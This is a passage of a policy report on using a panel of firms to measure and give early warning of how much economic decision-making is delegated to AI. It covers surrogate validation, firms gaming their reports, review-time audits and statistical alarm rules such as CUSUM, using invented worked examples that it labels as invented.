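The paradox can occur even if the surrogate helps everyone and the treatment has no side effects. Suppose a drug raises a protective hormone by one unit in 60 patients and lowers it by one unit in 40. Each unit adds one month of life for the 60 and three months for the 40. The average hormone level rises, but the patients lose a net 60 months of life (60 gained and 120 lost).

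### How many medical surrogates pass

Some surrogates do well in comparisons across trials. One is FEV1, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, which is used as a measure of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In an interview with Craven (2024, *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes*), Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, calls FEV1 a valid and strong proxy. Non-fatal heart attacks have failed as a surrogate for death. Weir and Taylor report that the link between preventing these heart attacks and preventing deaths didn't reach an acceptable level.

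*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024; senior author Ross) reviews 37 surrogate markers for chronic diseases other than cancer that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as suitable for drug trials. For 22 of them, it found no meta-analysis of clinical trials that related the effect on the marker to an effect on patients. The meta-analyses of the other 15 covered 109 pairs of a marker and an outcome. Only 59 pairs had a correlation or R², and only ten of the 59 had at least one result that met the review's standard of 0.85 for the correlation or 0.72 for R².

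A marker without a meta-analysis may still be a good surrogate, so this finding is mostly about missing evidence. The record for cancer is similar. Weir and Taylor cite a study of 194 FDA approvals based on surrogates, in which 61 percent had no documented correlation between the surrogate and deaths, and 5 percent had a high correlation. They also cite a comparison of 185 trials, in which trials using surrogates found effects 28 to 48 percent larger, on average, than trials using outcomes that matter to patients. A government that judged its policies by their effect on a delegation panel might similarly overestimate how well they work.

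### Treating policies as trials

Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of the evidence for a surrogate, which a delegation panel could adopt.

| Strength of evidence | For a medical surrogate | For a delegation panel |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | A plausible biological link | Sectors use the same AI models and face similar prices |
| Intermediate | The surrogate and the outcome are correlated | The panel's rate follows independent measurements of the economy |
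| Strongest | Treatments that change the surrogate also change the outcome | Policies that change the panel's rate also change the economy's |

Checking for shared exposure and calibrating the panel can provide only the weaker kinds of evidence. The strongest kind requires trials, and here each trial would be a policy or shock that changed delegation in one country. The surrogate effect xᵢ would be the change it caused in the panel's rate after one year, and the outcome yᵢ would be the change it caused in D, the economy-wide delegation rate, after four years. Both effects must be estimated against a comparison. If the panel's rate rises by 4 points in a country with a new rule and by 10 in a similar country without one, the rule's estimated effect is −6 points.

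These eight trials are invented:

| Policy or shock | Effect on the panel after one year (points) | Effect on D after four years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A court makes firms liable for unreviewed decisions | −12 | −7 |
| The main AI supplier leaves the country | −8 | −2 |
| A law requires human review of office decisions | −6 | −4 |
| The government taxes AI services | −2 | 0 |
| The government subsidises AI for small firms | +2 | +2 |
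| A local supplier halves its prices | +6 | +1 |
| Insurers begin to cover mistakes by AI | +8 | +6 |
| A regulator drops an old review requirement | +12 | +4 |

Both columns average zero, so the fitted line passes through the origin. Its slope is 230/496, or 0.46, so a policy that raises the panel's rate by 10 points would be expected to raise D by 4.6. The squared values of y sum to 126 and the squared errors from the line sum to 19.4, so R² is 1 − 19.4/126 = 0.85.

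An R² of 0.85 looks very good, but with only eight trials the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.97. The lower end is far below the German standard of 0.72. If R² stayed at 0.85, it would take about 38 trials to raise the lower end to 0.72.

The threshold is also high, at about 11 points. A policy that moves the panel by 8 points has a predicted effect on D of 3.7 points, but the 95 percent prediction interval runs from −1.2 to 8.6. At 12 points, the interval runs from 0.3 to 10.8, which just excludes zero. Only two shocks, the court ruling and the dropped requirement, were large enough that the panel could show the direction of their effect on D. In practice the threshold would be higher, because this calculation assumes that every effect in the table was measured exactly.

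### What a forecast needs and what a policy needs

The panel can be useful for forecasting, as extra heartbeats were, even if it doesn't respond to policy in the same way as the economy. If the panel's rate has regularly risen two years before D did, and the causes of delegation haven't changed, a further rise is a useful warning even if none of the panel's firms influences anyone else.

Using the panel to choose or judge a policy requires the stronger evidence, because a policy can change the panel's rate without changing what drives delegation elsewhere. Suppose lending is one of ten equally weighted sectors in a panel but accounts for only 1 percent of the economy's decisions. A new law makes lenders examine every loan application, and their delegation rate falls from 50 percent to zero, which lowers the panel's average by 5 points. If D has usually been half the panel's rate, applying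 that ratio gives a 2.5-point fall in D, but the law directly lowers D by only half a point.

The law could produce a version of the surrogate paradox. Suppose it applies only to large lenders, which the panel covers well, and slower decisions drive their customers to small lenders that automate everything. The panel's rate would fall while delegation across all lending rose. Firms might also change what they report once the government uses the panel as a target, which would make the panel's response even less informative.

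A government that receives only a warning still has to decide how to respond. Data from the panel could support a forecast that delegation is likely to reach 30 percent in 2030, for example, but not show whether a tax or a review requirement would prevent that. A good record of forecasts is evidence that the next forecast will be accurate, but not that either policy would work.

### The shortage of trials

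No trial of this kind has been completed, because nobody has measured D. A trial would need a policy or shock that affects some places and not others, measurements of both the panel and the economy before and after, and several years of follow-up. The release of a new AI model usually doesn't meet the first condition, since the model reaches many countries at about the same time.

Laws differ more between countries, but governments don't choose them at random. A government may restrict AI because delegation is already growing quickly, and the restriction could then appear to increase delegation. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* argues that a full test of a surrogate needs randomised trials for a similar reason. A patient's health can affect the treatment they receive, the surrogate and the outcome, so a correlation outside a randomised trial may reflect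 the patient's health rather than the treatment.

One large randomised trial can sometimes replace many if researchers compare its sites. A federal country could try this by introducing a review requirement in a random half of its regions two years before the others. Investigators would then compare the effect on the panel's firms in each region with the later effect on all firms there. But if a national software supplier changed its product everywhere to satisfy the new rule, the comparison regions would be affected too, and the trial would understate the effect.

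Even a successful trial of this kind would validate the panel mainly for review requirements. Weir and Taylor note that evidence from one class of treatment may not count as the strongest kind of evidence for another class. A panel that correctly measured the effect of a review requirement might therefore mismeasure the effect of a tax, which could affect sectors outside the panel in a different way.

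### The surrogate index

Economists have developed a method that needs fewer past trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measurements into a prediction of the long-term outcome. To learn how these measurements relate to the outcome, they use a dataset that doesn't need to record who received the policy being studied. They estimate the policy's effect on the measurements with a second dataset, which doesn't need to include the long-term outcome.

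In the simplest version, the estimated long-term effect is

γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …,

where each x is the policy's effect on one short-term measurement, and each γ shows how much that measurement adds to the prediction. Suppose a point of delegation in lending adds 0.3 points to predicted D, and a point in accounting adds 0.5. A policy that lowers delegation by 10 points in lending and 2 in accounting would then lower predicted D by 4 points. With lending as the only measurement, its coefficient might be 0.6, and the prediction would be a fall of 6. Including accounting helps to reveal that the policy mostly affected lending.

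Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term data, learned the relationship between early and long-term results from 13,725 people in three other places, and tried to estimate the 6.4-point effect from Riverside's early results. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

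| Data used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The naive estimate was too high from the second quarter onwards because the programme's effect faded. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls an estimate like this an "autosurrogate", which may also include a conversion factor. Multiplying a policy's effect on the panel's rate by a fixed ratio would be much the same. The index needed 18 months of data to come close, still far less than nine years. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index built from more than one month of data also worked well, giving nearly the same estimates as actual revenue over 18 months.

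The method depends on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness requires the people or places that receive the policy to be comparable with those that don't, after adjusting for known differences. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion, applied to all the short-term measurements together. Comparability requires the measurements to predict the outcome the same way in both datasets.

In Riverside, 18 months of data passed the test of surrogacy, since the remaining effect of the programme was only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside worked about 1 percentage point less in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate was still accurate, probably because a gap that affects everyone in Riverside equally cancels out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's.

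Without the assumptions, the early data barely narrow down the long-term effect. Dropping surrogacy widens the possible range to −18.6 to +12.4 points, and dropping only comparability gives −7.6 to +19.4. Athey and colleagues could test surrogacy because they had nine years of results, but someone with only the two separate datasets can't.

For delegation, the index would partly solve the problem. It could use a few years of data from several countries on the panel and D in place of dozens of past policy trials. It would also reduce the early sectors' influence on the prediction, because typical sectors could enter with their own coefficients.

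But the index is built from correlations, so relying on it can repeat the mistake doctors made about extra heartbeats. Suppose managers in some countries are unusually keen on AI, so firms there delegate more, both inside and outside the panel. The coefficients would then partly measure the managers' enthusiasm, which a new tax or law may not change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden common causes can make the index overestimate long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index to deal with them.

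The data might also not be comparable. The three other places in the Californian study ran versions of the same programme at the same time. But data on delegation from 2027 to 2030 would come from a period with different AI models, so it might be a poor guide to the effects of a policy adopted in 2031.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments may have to act before any of these tests is possible, as drug regulators sometimes do. The FDA grants full approval based on surrogates that are known to predict a benefit, but it can grant accelerated approval based on those that are only reasonably likely to predict one, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Weir and Taylor want regulators to use conditional approvals more often, followed by trials that measure the final outcome. Such trials have sometimes contradicted, or failed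 to confirm, the claim that a drug helps patients live longer.

A government could similarly adopt a policy for four years based on the panel's results, measure D before the policy starts and again near the end, and let the policy lapse unless D has changed by a stated amount relative to a comparison country. This costs more than watching the panel alone, but each policy would add one real trial to the eight invented ones above. Athey and colleagues recommend collecting such results in a shared library that records which short-term measurements have predicted which long-term effects.

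## When monitored firms change what they do or report

Reactivity is a change in behaviour or reporting caused by measurement. A bank in a delegation panel knows that auditors will read its records, and it may want the result to look high or low. Reactivity can take four forms, and the true delegation rate changes in only one of them. In a hypothetical example, a lender makes 1,000 loan decisions, and software settles 400 of them without review.

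| Effect | What the lender does | Recorded rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | Officers start to examine 200 of the 400 | 20% | 20% |
| Changed reporting | The lender falsely records a review for 200 of them | 20% | 40% |
| Changed classification | The lender renames 200 of them "pre-screening", which isn't on the panel's list | 25% | 40% |
| Exit | The lender leaves the panel | None | 40% |

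Exit also affects the panel's average. Suppose a panel has ten equally weighted lenders, five with a rate of 40 percent and five with a rate of 10 percent. If two of the lenders at 40 percent leave, the average falls from 25 to about 21 percent, even though no lender has changed its rate.

### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this original wording, which Takeda and Ueda date to 1975.

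The ratio between a delegation panel's reading and the economy-wide rate can change once the government uses the panel to control its members' behavior. Suppose the panel records 40 percent of decisions as unreviewed when the economy-wide rate is 20 percent, so analysts halve the panel's figure. The government then starts to fine panel members for unreviewed decisions, and the members halve their recorded rate by adding approvals that nobody takes seriously. The analysts now estimate 10 percent, although the economy-wide rate is still 20 percent.

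In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police departments solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. These confessions raised the share of crimes recorded as solved, even when the real burglars went free.

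In a 2007 study of American law schools and the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described two mechanisms that produce such changes. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A school's rank influences where strong applicants go and what other academics think of the school, and both affect its next rank. The other is commensuration, or turning different qualities into a single number, which makes unlike schools look comparable and draws attention to tiny differences between them. Schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted, and some put students with weaker test scores into part-time programmes that the ranking left out. Yale and Harvard did not withdraw their law schools from the ranking until November 2022, and the magazine could still rank them from public data.

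A delegation panel that published a rate for each bank could trigger both mechanisms. Customers might prefer a bank with a rate of 18 percent to one with a rate of 22 percent, even if the difference came from how the two banks keep their logs.

### Waiting times in England

The English health service gives some idea of how large these effects can be. From 2001 the government gave each health organisation a star rating based on about 50 targets, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shame and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined what happened to waiting times.

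The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. According to official figures, almost nobody in England in March 2003 had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

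Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 percent of patients being seen within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. The survey therefore suggests that nearly six times as many patients waited more than four hours as the official figures showed. Patients may misremember, and they may count the wait from a different moment than the hospital does. But the survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

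Bevan and Hood describe three of the four effects. Some hospitals changed their behaviour while their performance was being measured, by drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some changed their reports. In a third of the services, investigators found evidence that someone had "corrected" response times to fall under the limit. If times were recorded accurately, a graph of the number of responses at each time would decline unevenly past eight minutes, but some services had a spike just before eight minutes and a gap just after.

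Hospitals also changed how they classified things. Patients had to get a hospital bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Ambulance services labelled anywhere from under 10 percent to over 50 percent of calls life-threatening, which made their results hard to compare even without dishonesty.

The worst harm came from neglecting work that the targets left out. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. A panel that counts loan refusals could similarly lead a bank to move officers from fraud checks, which nobody counts, to work on refusals.

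Across the studies that Bevan and Hood quote, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed their figures. The lower number comes from spot checks at 41 hospital trusts, three of which had deliberately misreported their waiting lists. But 19 of the 41 had reporting errors in at least one indicator, so most of the bad data there was not shown to be deliberate. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and the true extent of gaming is unknown.

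A rule based on delegation rates could revive two habits from Soviet factories. If a regulator inspects every lender with a delegation rate above 30 percent, lenders have a reason to move to 29, including those that used to be at 10. If the regulator instead bases next year's limit on this year's rate, a lender has a reason to delegate more now to get a looser limit. Soviet managers understood this second problem well. A wise one would fulfil 105 percent of the plan but never 125, because the planners would demand the higher figure the following year.

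### When reporting brings a penalty

Governments face a similar temptation to delay reporting disease outbreaks, because other countries may respond by restricting trade and travel. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. Another government could conclude from this that it would do better to wait. China did not report the SARS outbreak to WHO until February 2003, about three months after the first known cases, though official secrecy probably mattered as much there as fear for the economy.

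The international rules of 2005 partly address this by letting WHO act on other sources, such as news reports, and ask the country to verify them. A delegation panel could use customers' complaints in the same way. If a lender reports that officers review every refusal, but applicants keep complaining that they were refused within two seconds of applying, auditors have a reason to visit.

Ecology has only a partial counterpart, since birds don't change their numbers in response to a survey, although forest managers can change them. If their superiors judge the forest by its hole-nesting birds, managers can put up nest boxes while loggers continue to remove the old trees that other animals need. The bird count would still be accurate, but it would no longer indicate much about the forest's condition. A software supplier could similarly give panel members a version with careful human review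 and sell everyone else the ordinary one.

### Firms that overstate AI and firms that hide it

Nearly all hospitals in England wanted to report shorter waits, so an analyst at least knew the direction of the error. Firms have reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal their use of AI, so the direction of the error in their reports is harder to know.

Firms may exaggerate how much work they delegate to AI to attract investors. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised over $40 million. They alleged that he told investors the app's AI completed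 purchases automatically, when the true automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. A panel that relied on such companies' announcements would have recorded work as delegated to AI when people were still doing it.

Managers can create the same pressure inside a firm. In April 2025 the head of the e-commerce company Shopify told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Employees then have a reason to run a document through a chatbot whether or not it helps, and to mention it afterwards. This would inflate figures for AI adoption more than the delegation rate, because employees can use a chatbot without letting it decide anything.

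Layoffs, liability and regulation can give firms reasons to under-report their use of AI. The employers that left New York's automation checkbox empty had little to gain by ticking it. New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how a definition can help firms avoid disclosure. It requires employers to publish a bias audit only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Researchers checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found published audits from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer can decide for itself that its recruiters still make the decisions. A state audit in December 2025 suggested that closer inspection would find more problems. The city agency had found one among 32 companies, and the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones in the same group.

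The direction of the bias can also change over time. Allen suggests that firms may at first have been reluctant to report AI use because they worried about its security, while senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. He offers this as a possibility for research and doesn't test it. If he is right, the shift could greatly distort a trend. Suppose 40 percent of firms use AI in each of two years. If the survey is 5 points too low in the first year and 5 too high in the second, it would show use rising from 35 to 45 percent when it hadn't changed.

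Some of what managers report is wrong because they don't know how their employees use AI. Allen cites early surveys in which employees often used AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. A clerk who lets a chatbot on a private account decide which invoices to query has delegated those decisions, but neither the firm's questionnaire nor its logs will include them.

A firm can have reasons to overstate its AI delegation to one audience and understate it to another. A lender might tell investors that AI handles 80 percent of applications and tell its regulator that an officer decides every one. Both statements could be literally true if the officers only click "confirm". Comparing what a firm tells different audiences takes little effort, and a large gap is a good reason for an audit.

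### How an approval step can hide delegation

Adding an approval step is probably the easiest way for a firm to lower its recorded delegation rate, since it costs almost nothing and the software still makes the decisions. The log then contains an officer's name and a time for every decision. An auditor who only checks whether the approval field is filled in will record a rate of zero, even if nobody read any of the files.

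ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The software predated the current wave of AI and was fairly simple, matching tests to diagnoses, but the arrangement would look the same if a language model did the flagging.

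Review times are therefore useful evidence, at least until firms learn that auditors use them. If the panel announced that it would treat anything under 60 seconds as unreviewed, a firm could program its system to keep each file on screen for 61 seconds. The ambulance data suggest looking for a spike just above the limit, which would be suspicious because real review times vary a lot with the complexity of the file. Operators could also keep the exact limit secret until after each round, or change it.

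### Remedies and what they cost

System logs remove much of a firm's opportunity to change what it reports, because a manager no longer fills in a figure. Unlike self-reports, they can also show decisions the firm made before it knew anyone would look. Auditors who choose a firm in June, for example, can read its logs from the previous year. But logs contain customers' data and trade secrets, so storing them securely is expensive. Many small firms don't keep adequate logs, and a log of clicks can't show what an officer read.

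Confidentiality weakens firms' motive to change what they do or report. If operators publish only sector totals, a bank can't attract customers or impress investors by changing its own figure. Confidentiality is harder to maintain in a sector with few firms. If five lenders dominate a total, anyone could guess which one caused a jump. Confidentiality also stops outsiders from checking the figures. Bevan and Hood point out that public criticism of managers limited gaming even in the Soviet Union, and a confidential panel would lose that check. The rates of public bodies such as benefits offices should arguably be public anyway, because citizens can't go elsewhere for the service.

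Keeping sites undisclosed or rotating them makes it harder for firms to time their gaming. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working. Operators can publish their method for drawing firms at random without announcing the draw in advance. However, the selected firms soon learn they are in the panel, because auditors have to ask them for access. Rotating firms faster gives each one less time to adapt but makes the estimated trend less precise.

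Audits of a subsample deter misreporting if firms expect to be caught eventually. If auditors visit a random tenth of the panel each quarter, a firm that misreports for three years has a 72 percent chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.9¹²). If auditors detect the misreporting on only half of such visits, the chance of being caught falls to 46 percent. That is a weak deterrent for a firm with a lot to hide, but analysts can also use the visits to measure the average error and correct for it. Auditors should talk to staff as well as read files. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip-off from an employee.

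**Keeping the panel apart from enforcement** is probably the most important of these measures, because it removes the main reason to hide delegation. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census but not the voting figures, even though the voting figures had far more elaborate safeguards. He thought they were right, because jobs and money had long depended on votes and hardly anything had depended on the census. The drawback of separation is that auditors may discover something harmful, such as a hospital discharging patients without any doctor's review, and be unable to tell the regulator. Operators would need a narrow exception for immediate danger to life, stated before any firm joins. Separation can also fail later, if a government wants to act on delegation and the panel's files contain the best list of offenders. A legal ban on using the files for enforcement would make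 the promise of separation more believable than a policy that the next minister can drop.

None of this removes firms' incentive to impress investors, which exists with or without the panel. Logs and visits protect better against the effects of that incentive.

### When a reaction is welcome

One reply to all these worries is that some reactivity is good. If a lender learns that auditors will visit, and its officers start reading files they used to pass along unread, applicants benefit. People who worry about gradual loss of control would presumably want more of this.

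Even if only the panel's firms react to monitoring, the panel becomes a poor measure of the economy. Suppose its members' true delegation rate falls from 40 to 25 percent while other firms' rates stay the same. The panel's figure is then correct for its members but too low for the economy. If membership rotates, operators can estimate the effect by comparing long-standing members with the logs that new members kept before they were selected. If long-standing members are at 25 percent and the new members' earlier logs show 40, monitoring may account for about 15 points. Part of the gap could instead come from heavy delegators leaving the panel, so operators should first check the rates of the firms that quit. The new members' earlier logs would also provide an estimate for the economy that is less affected by monitoring.

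The fall is welcome only if the new review is real. Planted errors, described earlier, test this directly, but they take effort and a firm may learn to spot them. There are other ways to detect rubber-stamping, which *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* treats as a sign that people have lost power.

Investigators could give officers 200 past files without the software's recommendation. Suppose the officers disagree with the software on 30 of them, or 15 percent, but overrule it only 1 percent of the time in their daily work. Seeing the recommendation then seems to change their decision in most of the cases where they would have disagreed with it. Investigators would need to compare the 15 percent with how often officers disagree with each other, because two careful officers may differ on 12 percent of files. Some recommendations may also contain information that rightly changes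 an officer's mind.

Software updates provide another test, because if an update makes the system wrong three times as often and the override rate stays flat, the officers probably aren't reading.

Real review also takes paid staff time. If a lender claims to have restored review of 200 applications a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes, the work needs about 33 staff hours a day, or more than four full-time officers. Auditors can check the payroll for them. If the lender has hired nobody, moved nobody from other work and built up no backlog, the applications are probably still going through unread.

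## Setting the alarm rule and judging its performance

A panel can give early warning only if its operators decide beforehand which readings count as an alarm. Most alarm rules in surveillance have three parts. The baseline is the reading to expect when nothing unusual is happening, the threshold is how far above the baseline a reading has to be, and the persistence rule is how long readings have to stay that high.

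Suppose chance alone puts 5 percent of a panel's quarterly readings above the threshold. Operators who respond to every high reading would have about two false alarms in ten years. If they wait for two high readings in a row, they would have about one in a century, provided the errors in successive quarters are independent. Waiting also delays their response to a real rise by three months.

### How flu networks set a threshold

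Many European countries use the Moving Epidemic Method, which calculates a threshold from past winters. Ontas (2026), in *Establishing influenza epidemic thresholds and intensity levels in Türkiye*, applied it to ten seasons of data from Türkiye's sentinel doctors. The weekly reading was the share of patients' swabs that contained influenza. The method has three steps:

1. Find the epidemic weeks in each past season. The method looks for the run of consecutive weeks with the largest share of the season's total, and lengthens the run until another week would add very little.
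2. Take the highest readings from before each epidemic, three per season in this case, and calculate their mean and standard deviation. The threshold is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations.
3. Use the highest readings from during the epidemics to set further thresholds for medium, high and very high intensity.

For Türkiye, the epidemic threshold was 10.6 percent of swabs, and the three higher thresholds were about 43, 61 and 71 percent. Only one of the ten seasons reached high intensity.

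Ontas tested the method by leaving out each season in turn. The threshold was exceeded in 77 percent of epidemic weeks and not exceeded in 88 percent of the others, and 83 percent of the weeks above it were epidemic weeks. *Influenza surveillance* (Rakocevic, Grgurevic and colleagues, 2019) reported higher figures for Montenegro, at 90, 98 and 94 percent. But both studies used the first step of the method to decide which weeks counted as epidemic. The tests therefore show how well a threshold fixed in advance agrees with the same method applied in hindsight, not with an independent record.

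Thresholds don't transfer easily between places. The same calculation for South West Europe gave 20.4 percent, nearly twice Türkiye's figure, and Ontas suspects that doctors in South West Europe swab patients more selectively. A delegation threshold from a country with strict auditors could likewise be wrong for one with lenient auditors.

### Adding up small deviations

A threshold for single readings can miss a small but lasting change. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up deviations from the baseline instead. Operators first standardise each reading by subtracting the baseline and dividing by the usual standard deviation, so a reading of 2 is two standard deviations above normal. They then calculate

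Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

where zₜ is the standardised reading and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k pulls the sum down in normal times, and resetting negative sums to zero prevents a quiet period from hiding a later rise.

Here is an invented series with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4:

| Reading | Standardised value | Cumulative sum |
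|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth reading, although no single reading would have crossed the common limit of three standard deviations.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a formula for the average number of readings between false alarms. With these settings, the average is about 338 readings, or 84 years for a quarterly panel. By the same formula, detecting a lasting rise of one standard deviation takes about eight readings on average, or two years. That delay could use up most of a two-year lead time. Monthly readings would shorten it to eight months if they were equally precise, but false alarms would then come about every 28 years.

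*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares CUSUM with a chart that judges each reading separately. With its limit set at 5, CUSUM takes about 10 readings to detect a rise of one standard deviation, while the other chart takes 44. For a sudden rise of three standard deviations, the single-reading chart is slightly faster, taking 2.0 readings compared with 2.6 for CUSUM, and operators often run both charts.

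These figures assume that errors in successive readings are independent. A delegation panel would mostly revisit the same firms, so if the March reading is too high, the June reading probably will be too. Bourazas shows that a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 when neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

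### Why a rising series is harder

Flu returns to a low level every summer, which gives epidemiologists a baseline. The Moving Epidemic Method needs one wave per season and several comparable seasons. *Influenza surveillance in Europe*, which compared countries' thresholds, included only countries with at least six consecutive seasons of data and no major change in their surveillance. AI delegation may keep rising without returning to a baseline, and it has no past seasons from which to calculate a threshold.

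If delegation rises steadily, an alarm with a fixed baseline will eventually sound. Suppose a panel's baseline is 10 percent, its usual standard deviation is 2 points, and delegation rises by 2 points a quarter. The standardised readings are 1, 2 and 3, so the CUSUM reaches 0.5, 2 and 4.5 and the alarm sounds in the third quarter. It then stays on for as long as delegation keeps rising. The alarm is correct, but the government learns from it only that delegation is higher than it used to be.

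Operators could use the expected trend as the baseline, so that only a departure from it sets off the alarm. But if they refit the trend every quarter, a gradual acceleration becomes part of the baseline and may never set off the alarm. It would be safer to fix the expected trend for two years, publish it, and explain any revision.

### Level, acceleration or forecast

An alarm on level sounds when D, the economy-wide delegation rate, passes a stated figure such as 30 percent. It is easy to explain and needs no theory of how delegation spreads. But it sounds late unless the government sets the figure well below the level that concerns it.

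An alarm on acceleration sounds when delegation starts to grow faster, which depends on the unit of measurement. On the logistic curve described earlier, with a growth rate of 0.5 a year, D goes from 5 percent to 8.0, 12.5 and 19.1 percent over three years. The yearly rise increases from 3 percentage points to 6.6 although the growth rate hasn't changed. An alarm based on percentage points would sound during this ordinary growth, so operators should look for a change in how fast the log-odds grow.

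Acceleration is also hard to measure because it is the difference between two changes. If each reading has an independent standard error of 2 points, the difference between one year's rise and the next has a standard error of 4.9 points. The rise would have to grow by nearly 10 points from one year to the next before chance became an unlikely explanation. More frequent readings and a fitted curve would help, but an acceleration alarm will always need better data than a level alarm.

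A forecast alarm sounds when D is likely to pass a stated level within a stated time, such as 30 percent within three years. Suppose D is now 15 percent. Its log-odds must rise by 0.89 to reach 30 percent, so D will reach that level in time if its log-odds grow by at least 0.30 a year. If analysts estimate the growth rate at 0.35 a year, with a standard error of 0.10, the probability of this is about 70 percent. That probability is less certain than the calculation implies, because the calculation leaves out errors in D and any sudden change caused by a new model.

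The three rules can disagree completely, as these invented economies show. The acceleration alarm sounds if the growth rate rises by 0.2 or more in a year.

| Economy | D now | Growth rate last year and this year | D above 30% | Acceleration | D will pass 30% within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low but speeding up | 2% | 0.2, then 0.6 | No | Alarm | No |
| Rising steadily | 18% | 0.4, then 0.4 | No | No | Alarm |
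| High and flat | 35% | 0, then 0 | Alarm | No | Already passed |

The forecast alarm seems best for a government that wants time to prepare, because its designers can change the three years to match the usable warning time the government needs. But it depends on calibration more than the other alarms do, so a new panel might have to begin with an acceleration alarm for each sector and add forecasts once it has benchmarks. Running several alarms raises the risk of a false alarm. If each of three independent alarms has a 10 percent chance of sounding falsely in a year, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will.

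### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate alarm can be wrong more often than right if the event is rare. Suppose delegation has a 10 percent chance of accelerating sharply in any year. The alarm catches 80 percent of these accelerations and sounds falsely in 10 percent of the other years. In 100 such years, there would be ten accelerations, eight of them with an alarm, and 90 ordinary years, nine of them with an alarm. Only 8 of the 17 alarms, or 47 percent, would be right. This share is the positive predictive value:

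PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Here p is the yearly chance of an acceleration, s is the sensitivity, and f is the false alarm rate. Catching every acceleration would raise the PPV only to 53 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2 percent instead would raise it to 82 percent. If an acceleration had only a 2 percent yearly chance, the original alarm would be right 14 percent of the time.

The flu threshold in Türkiye did much better, with a PPV of 83 percent, partly because epidemic weeks are common during the flu season. Ontas's figures imply that about four in ten weeks were epidemic weeks. With the same sensitivity and specificity, an alarm for an event with a 10 percent chance would have a PPV of 42 percent.

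Designers of flu alarms often put avoiding false alarms first. *Integrated Detection and Prediction of Influenza Activity for Real-Time Surveillance*, which tested an alarm in a Swedish county, gave specificity priority over sensitivity. It is less clear that a delegation panel should do the same, because a government may have only one chance to detect the main shift to AI, whereas a flu network that misses the start of one epidemic can do better the next winter.

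### The recession that didn't come

The Leading Economic Index is a close economic counterpart to a sentinel panel. The Conference Board, an American business research group, builds it from ten monthly measures to predict turning points in the economy. From the summer of 2022 the index signalled a coming recession in the United States, but none followed.

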